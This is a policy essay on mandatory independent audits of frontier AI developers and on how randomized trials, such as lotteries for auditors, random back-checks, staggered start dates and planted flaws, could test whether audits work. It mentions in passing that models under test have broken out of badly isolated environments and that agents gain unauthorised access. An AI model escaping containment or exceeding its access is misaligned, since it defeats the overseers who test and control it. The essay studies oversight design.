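The other complaint is that these audits examine the wrong harms. The American measures concern disasters with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That definition excludes biased hiring tools, as well as chatbots that encourage vulnerable users to harm themselves one at a time, however many people they affect. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also cover self-harm and addiction to AI. Legislators can address such harms in other laws, and the FRONTIER Act would leave state laws protecting children in place. But customers may read "independently audited" as a broader assurance than it is.

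### Cost and secrecy

Industry groups object that audits would expose valuable secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the federal bill could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The worry is legitimate, because an auditor with several clients will know the secrets of competing companies, and each additional person with access to a model gives thieves another way to steal it. Having auditors read documents on site reduces the risk but makes the audit slower and easier for the company to control.

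A second objection is that developers may face a different audit in every state. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan, presents a single national standard as one of the bill's benefits. One good audit would be better than several overlapping ones. But a weak federal rule would stop states from trying stronger ones, and researchers would be unable to compare different states' rules.

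Audit fees are a weak objection for companies this large. A developer that barely met the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold would spend about $333 million a year on AI, so a $1 million audit would add 0.3%. Staff time and delayed releases could cost far more, but nobody has published a good estimate of either. The best argument for waiting is probably that auditing methods are immature. An audit that mostly checks documents could take up the time of scarce experts who would find more by testing models.

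OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement that an independent organisation judge the largest companies' safeguards, though it has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had not backed a federal mandate of this kind before. A mandate is attractive to a developer that already admits outside testers, because its rivals would have to admit them too. OpenAI's support makes it harder to argue that audits are unworkable, but a company may accept an audit because it expects to pass.

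## How a trial of AI audits could be run

A randomized trial could show whether audits make AI developers' models safer, but there are very few frontier developers to randomize. Suppose a regulator randomly picks three of six developers to audit. There are only 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even if the audits did nothing, the three audited companies would be the safest three one time in 20. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.05 one-sided and 0.10 two-sided, so even if the audited companies were the three safest, the result would miss the usual two-sided 5% standard.

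*Randomizing Law* (Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, 2011) retells the statistician Ronald Fisher's example of a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher proposed giving her eight cups, four of each kind, in random order. Someone who was only guessing would sort them perfectly one time in 70. By the same reasoning, if a trial audited four of eight developers, chosen at random, the smallest possible one-sided p-value would be 1 in 70, or about 0.014.

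Pairing similar developers before randomly assigning them normally makes a trial more precise, but here it would make the problem worse. Three pairs allow only eight assignments (2³), so the smallest possible one-sided p-value rises to 0.125.

### Units other than frontier developers

Researchers can get around this by drawing lots among something more numerous.

| Unit | Why it helps | Main drawback |
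|---|---|---|
| Safety claim | One developer makes many | The same staff may write audited and unaudited claims |
| Model release | Each developer makes several | A new model may inherit faults and repairs from the last one |
| Smaller developer | There are many more of them | Their models and safety teams differ from those at the frontier |
| Business that deploys AI | There are thousands | The audit covers one use of a model, not its most dangerous abilities |

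Whichever unit the trial uses, it needs clear limits. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluator's finding should apply only to a stated version of a system and a stated use, because a change in either can change the risk. A claim such as "This version refuses at least 95% of the requests in this test" could be entered in a lottery because two teams could check it and get the same answer, while "Our models are safe" is too vague.

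### How many units a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided 5% test. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄, the number of units needed in each group is about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

If better auditing cut false safety claims from 29% to 6%, about the same improvement as in Gujarat, a trial would need 42 units in each group to detect it. For an outcome measured in standard deviations, detecting a fall of d takes about 15.7/d² units per group, so detecting a fall of 0.21, as in Gujarat's pollution, would take 356 per group.

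| Effect to detect | Units per group, 5% test | Units per group, 0.5% test |
|---|---|---|
| False claims fall from 29% to 6% | 42 | 72 |
| False claims fall from 29% to 20% | 358 | 607 |
| Harm falls by 0.21 standard deviations | 356 | 604 |
| Harm falls by 0.10 standard deviations | 1,570 | 2,663 |

The last column uses the stricter threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for new causal claims about AI, on the grounds that early false positives would set bad precedents for a young field.

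A trial of AI audits should be designed to detect smaller effects than the one found in Gujarat. Judging by its confidence interval, the Gujarat trial had only slightly better than even odds of detecting a 0.21 fall in pollution, and trials that narrowly detect an effect tend to overestimate it. Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals.

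It is feasible to run a trial of whether audits make claims more truthful, but testing whether they reduce harm would probably require hundreds or thousands of units. Only businesses that deploy AI, and perhaps smaller developers, are numerous enough.

### Claims from the same company

The figure of 42 per group assumes that the claims are independent. But claims from one developer are likely to resemble each other, since a careful company will be careful about most of them. Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, which is 0 if claims from the same developer are no more alike than claims from different developers, and 1 if each developer's claims are either all true or all false.

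Suppose six developers make 14 claims each, 84 in total, and the correlation is 0.2. If the lottery assigns whole developers to be audited or not, the effective number of claims is

84 / (1 + (14 − 1) × 0.2) = 84 / 3.6 ≈ 23

The trial needs 84 independent claims but has the equivalent of 23. Collecting more claims from the same developers would hardly help, because with a correlation of 0.2 between claims from the same developer, each developer can contribute at most the equivalent of five independent claims (1/0.2). Six developers could contribute at most 30, however many claims they made. To reach 84, the trial would need about 22 developers with 14 claims each.

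Drawing lots within each developer solves this problem. If seven of each developer's 14 claims go into each group, a careful developer improves both groups' results equally, and the differences between developers cancel out. The 84 claims then provide as much information as 105 independent ones (84/0.8), provided that auditing has a similar effect at every developer. The number of possible assignments also rises from 20 to more than 10²¹, which makes the lower limit on the p-value negligible.

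Drawing lots among single claims increases the risk of spillover, meaning that the audits also change the claims in the control group. An engineer who expects a check on one claim may become more careful about all of them. If the unaudited claims got half the benefit, their false rate would fall to 17.5%, and the trial would need 122 claims per group to detect the remaining difference. Researchers could reduce spillover by drawing lots among teams or product lines instead, but that would bring back some of the clustering.

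### Precedents and current pilots

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has already tested a rule change on companies that did not volunteer. From May 2005 to August 2007, it exempted a third of the 3,000 companies in a stock index from certain limits on short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall. The SEC ranked the companies on each exchange by trading volume and exempted every third one, which Abramowicz and colleagues consider as good as choosing them at random. The limits reduced short selling by about 8% but did not change the gap between buying and selling prices.

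Abramowicz and colleagues proposed a randomized test of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law that tightened American financial reporting after the Enron scandal. The SEC would suspend the law's most disputed requirements, including those on internal financial controls, for a random set of companies. This would have been close to a trial of auditing rules.

Nobody seems to have run a randomized trial of AI audits, and the current pilots have no comparison group. Connecticut's pilot is the most advanced. The state can approve up to five private verifiers from July 2027, according to an April analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Each verifier must propose an acceptable level of risk, a way to measure it and a target to meet. The state has to evaluate the program by the end of 2028, partly by whether the program met those targets. The analysis mentions no control group, so even if verified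 models meet every target, the evaluation may not show whether verification improved them or safer companies chose to sign up.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a pilot inside a frontier developer. Auditors would question staff about research that AI had largely carried out, to see whether any human understood it. The pilot would include at least 22 audits because, if one in ten pieces of work would fail, 22 random audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Two auditors would grade each case separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditor time and 150 hours of staff time.

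Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the auditors found no gaps, the pilot could not show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak. It would help to include known failures, for example by having a few volunteers present work they had never seen. A good auditor should fail them. To learn whether the audits also make staff understand more, the developer could randomly choose which teams are eligible for audits, then test the staff of both eligible and ineligible teams at the end.

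The existing trials known as "AI evaluation RCTs" or "uplift studies" randomly give some people access to an AI system and measure how it changes their work, learning or ability to do harm. In one such trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges deciding on bail received a computer-generated risk score for some defendants but not for others, as Law360 reports. These trials can show whether a tool helps its users, but not whether auditing the tool's maker would improve the tool. Their methods are still well suited to a trial of audits. Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to register their plans in advance, record the exact version of a model and choose units that limit spillover.

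### Auditors chosen by lottery

The most direct test of the Gujarat reform would compare auditors whom developers choose and pay with auditors chosen at random and paid from a common fund. The units of the trial could be model releases or smaller developers.

1. An oversight body draws up a list of qualified auditors and removes any with a conflict of interest.
2. Companies pay into a fund that covers the full cost of the audits.
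3. A lottery divides the audits into two groups. In one, the company hires its own auditor. In the other, a second draw picks the auditor and the fund pays a fixed fee.
4. A separate team, which doesn't know which group an audit belongs to, back-checks the same share of findings in both.

The outcome is the false-compliance rate. The trial could also separate the effect of taking away the company's choice of auditor from the effect of paying auditors centrally, which the Gujarat trial did not do. Researchers could assign 21 audits to each of the four combinations of choice and payment. They could then estimate the average effect of removing choice by comparing the 42 lottery audits with the other 42, and the average effect of central payment by regrouping the same 84 audits by payment method. The trial would be too small to tell whether the two changes work better together.

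The main bias would come from companies that obstruct an auditor they did not choose. Researchers should keep every company in its original group and count a refused audit as a failure to verify, because dropping obstructed audits would remove the least cooperative companies from the lottery group. Kalkar and colleagues would let a company challenge an assigned auditor for a documented conflict of interest or lack of expertise. The administrator should then draw another name from the same list.

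Developers would have to agree to have auditors assigned to them, or a legislature would have to compel them, since current laws let them pick their own. Some proposals come close to what the trial needs. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a fund administrator assign evaluators by rotation or competition. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group ARI, would eventually have the government assign a verifier for each area of risk. When several auditors are equally suitable, choosing by lottery would be as fair as rotation and would produce better evidence.

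### Random back-checks of safety claims

A back-check can be a treatment, because a developer who expects one may be more careful, or a measurement of whether a claim was true. A trial has to keep these two uses separate. If researchers measured only the claims that were likely to be checked anyway, they would have no comparison group.

The developer would first register each planned claim, including the model version, the test and the result that would count as success. A computer would then assign each claim either a 50% or a 5% chance of a public back-check, and the developer would see which. After the developer published its claims, an outside team would rerun every test. The team would publish the results only for claims drawn for a public back-check and keep the rest confidential for the study. The developer would know all this from the start, so the trial would need no deception.

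The outcome is the share of registered claims that fail the rerun. It has to include claims that the developer later withdrew or reworded, because the easiest way for developers to respond to a likely check is to claim less or be vaguer. If developers in the high-odds group only dropped their boldest claims, their remaining claims would look more truthful even though their work hadn't changed. Researchers should also report withdrawals separately, because readers benefit when a false claim is withdrawn but lose information when a true one is.

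A single developer could agree to this trial without waiting for a law, although the result would apply only to that company. It would have to keep old model versions available and let outsiders run them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies also promise not to view or train on an auditor's test questions without permission, since otherwise a repeated test might measure whether the model had memorized the questions. If each rerun took about 45 hours of auditors' time, as Bodkin and colleagues plan for each of their audits, checking 84 claims would take about 3,800 hours, or about a year's work for two people.

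### Staggered start dates

Even if a law will eventually require every developer to be audited, a lottery can decide who goes first. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. For example, 40 smaller developers could be randomly split into four groups of ten, with each group starting audits at a different time.

| Group | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 | Months 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
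| A | No audit | Audit | Audit | Audit | Audit |
| B | No audit | No audit | Audit | Audit | Audit |
| C | No audit | No audit | No audit | Audit | Audit |
| D | No audit | No audit | No audit | No audit | Audit |

An independent team tests every company's models in each six-month period, for example by counting how many of a fixed set of attacks get past their safeguards. Researchers then compare audited companies with those still waiting for their first audit in the same period. Comparing each company only before and after its first audit could overstate the effect of audits, because safeguards across the industry may be improving anyway.

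Starting audits at six frontier developers one at a time, in random order, also makes stronger statistical evidence possible. There are 720 possible orders, compared with 20 ways to choose three of the six for auditing, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value falls from 0.05 to about 0.0014. But with only six companies, ordinary differences between them could still hide any effect that isn't large.

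Companies that know their audit date may start preparing early, as many plants did in the Surat monitors trial. This would make the audits look less effective than they are. Shorter notice would reduce this problem, though companies need some time to prepare their records. The design also cannot measure effects that take years to appear, because no unaudited companies remain for comparison after month 24.

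The body that sets the start dates would have to agree to assign them by lottery, but the companies might not need to agree. Illinois could have used a lottery if its law had not set the same date for every large developer. Connecticut could still use one if more companies apply than its verifiers can handle in the first year. Participation there will be voluntary, so the results might not apply to companies that would never volunteer, but the lottery would make the early and late groups comparable.

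### An audit with and without a consequence

The Surat trials suggest that information alone may achieve little, but nobody has tested this for AI audits. A trial could divide businesses that use AI, for instance to screen job applicants, into three groups. Businesses in the first group would not be audited during the trial. Those in the second would be audited and receive the report. Those in the third would have the same audit but also face a penalty if they didn't fix serious faults within 90 days.

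A government purchasing office could run such a trial by suspending contracts, and an insurer could run one by raising premiums. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. A trial could test whether premiums set by such an insurer change developers' behaviour more than an audit report does.

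The outcome should be the number of serious faults that an independent team finds in each of the three groups at the end. The auditors' own reports would be too unreliable, because a penalty gives businesses a reason to hide faults and auditors a reason to overlook them. If 50% of the businesses with an audit alone fixed their serious faults, compared with 70% of those that also faced a penalty, the trial would need about 93 businesses in each group to detect the difference.

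Companies will object to penalties that their competitors escape by luck. One solution, based on the SEC's approach, is to make the penalty the general rule and temporarily exempt some companies by lottery. Companies are more likely to accept a lottery for relief than a lottery for punishment, although both compare penalized companies with exempt ones. Abramowicz and colleagues note that trials requiring consent can usually test only something more lenient than the current rule, so the choice of starting rule matters a great deal. The authority that imposes the penalty must agree to either lottery, and it should never exempt a company from fixing a fault that puts people in immediate danger.

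### Planted flaws in live audits

Planting flaws in some real audits would add what the laboratory tests lack, a paying client who might prefer the auditors to keep quiet.

1. The oversight body and a few sealed-off staff at the developer prepare an altered copy of the model, or insert a false entry into a copy of its test records.
2. A lottery decides which audits receive an altered copy and which type of auditor does each audit, for example one chosen by the developer or one chosen by lot.
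3. The auditors know that some audits contain a planted flaw, but not which ones.
4. The auditors file their working notes with the oversight body as they go, then submit their final report.
5. The oversight body reveals the flaw before anyone acts on the report, and the auditors finish their work on the real model.

If a planted flaw is missing from the report, the auditors' notes can be checked to see whether they failed to detect it or detected it but didn't report it. A trial would need about 58 audits with planted flaws in each group to distinguish auditors who report 75% of those flaws from auditors who report 50%. It would also need some audits without planted flaws to measure false alarms.

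The developer's staff who deal with the auditors must not know about the flaw either. If they did, they would have no reason to press the auditors to leave it out of their report, and the trial could not measure that pressure as intended.

The main bias is that auditors may search harder when they know about the planted faults, so the trial would overstate how well they do in ordinary audits. If planting faults became a permanent part of auditing, that extra effort would be a benefit. The developer's leaders, the auditors and the regulator would have to agree to the trial in advance, partly so that nobody is penalized for a fault the trial created. The altered model must also stay in a secure test environment, since models under test have broken out of badly isolated ones.

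### Is it ethical to leave some companies unaudited?

Activists have objected to trials that randomize legal aid and bail tools, according to Law360. The same objection applies to randomizing AI audits, because if audits prevent harm, people who use an unaudited model face more risk than people who use an audited one.

Abramowicz and colleagues reply that a government that may apply a rule to everyone may also apply it to a few chosen at random, unless people have a right to equal treatment in that respect. They add that the effects of new policies are uncertain anyway, and that randomizing a policy at least produces better information. This argument is strong when nobody knows whether the policy works, but weaker when people who never agreed to take part could suffer severe harm, as the public could from a dangerous frontier model.

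The objection is weakest when there aren't enough auditors for every company. Some companies will then go unaudited anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to choose among companies with similar risks. For the most dangerous models, a trial can compare two kinds of audit rather than an audit with no audit.

Researchers will sometimes find a serious fault at a company in the control group. They should record it and then tell the company at once. The first measurement remains valid because they took it before the warning. Later comparisons will understate the effect of audits, since the control group will have received some of the benefit, but researchers should accept this rather than conceal a danger.

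### Changing models and rare disasters

Developers may replace a model several times during a two-year trial. For a back-check, researchers can keep a copy of the version that the claim described. In a longer trial, the treatment is the yearly audit rather than any particular model, so new releases are part of what the audit is meant to influence. But a result from 2027 may still be a poor guide to the models of 2030, and Kelly and colleagues accept that their guidelines do not fully solve this.

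Catastrophes are too rare to serve as the trial's outcome. Suppose each developer had a 1% chance of causing one in any year, and audits cut that to 0.5%. To detect the difference, a trial would need to follow about 4,700 developers in each group for a year. With three developers in each group, it would have to run for more than 1,500 years.

A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986 (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). Nine successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

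Trials therefore have to measure more common events that plausibly lead to disaster, such as successful attacks on safeguards, unauthorised access by agents or planted flaws that nobody reported. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports counting simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened. Companies could improve their results on a measure without reducing the risk, as the South African hospitals did with their accreditation scores. Using several measures, and keeping at least one secret until the end, would make that harder.

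### Good behaviour that ends with the trial

Companies may take more care because they know researchers are watching. If the researchers test both groups in the same way, the extra care will raise standards in both and mostly cancel out when they are compared. Audits may also work for a year and then lose their effect, as attendance checks did with the nurses in Rajasthan. Researchers should therefore keep measuring for at least a year or two after the novelty has worn off, and run some tests unannounced.

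Short trials can also mislead because companies expect them to end. Abramowicz and colleagues proposed suspending the Sarbanes-Oxley rules for up to several years, since no company would dismantle an expensive control system that it would soon have to rebuild. Similarly, an AI developer might not hire a permanent safety team for a six-month audit scheme.

A developer that dislikes audits might behave unusually well while in the unaudited group to make audits seem pointless. One company could noticeably shift the average in a trial of six developers but would have little effect among several hundred businesses, which is another reason to begin with the companies that deploy AI.

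### Should laws wait for the results?

Some researchers and politicians want strong evidence before governments impose strict rules on AI. Casper and colleagues quote Bommasani and colleagues, who argue that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for risks before making commitments that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues also quote California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who said when he vetoed an earlier safety bill that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence.

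Casper and colleagues answer that setting the standard of evidence too high can prevent anyone from gathering that evidence, because AI companies hold most of it and choose what to disclose. They also compare these calls for more research to the ones the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries once used to delay regulation. The comparison is unfair to people who ask for evidence in good faith, but the point about access is right. Nobody can measure how many of a developer's safety claims are false without a way to check them, and developers have little reason to offer one. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first rules to produce information.

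A mandate with randomly staggered start dates would give both sides much of what they want. Audits would begin without waiting for proof that they work, and comparing audited companies with those still waiting would provide evidence on whether to keep them. To stop the trial from becoming an excuse for delay, legislators could write the next step into the law. Abramowicz and colleagues call this a self-executing experiment, in which the result automatically changes the rule. For example, a law might extend audits to every company on a fixed date unless the trial had shown that they made too little difference to justify their cost. An inconclusive result would then leave the audits in place, so companies that wanted to end them would have a reason to help make the trial large enough to give a clear answer.
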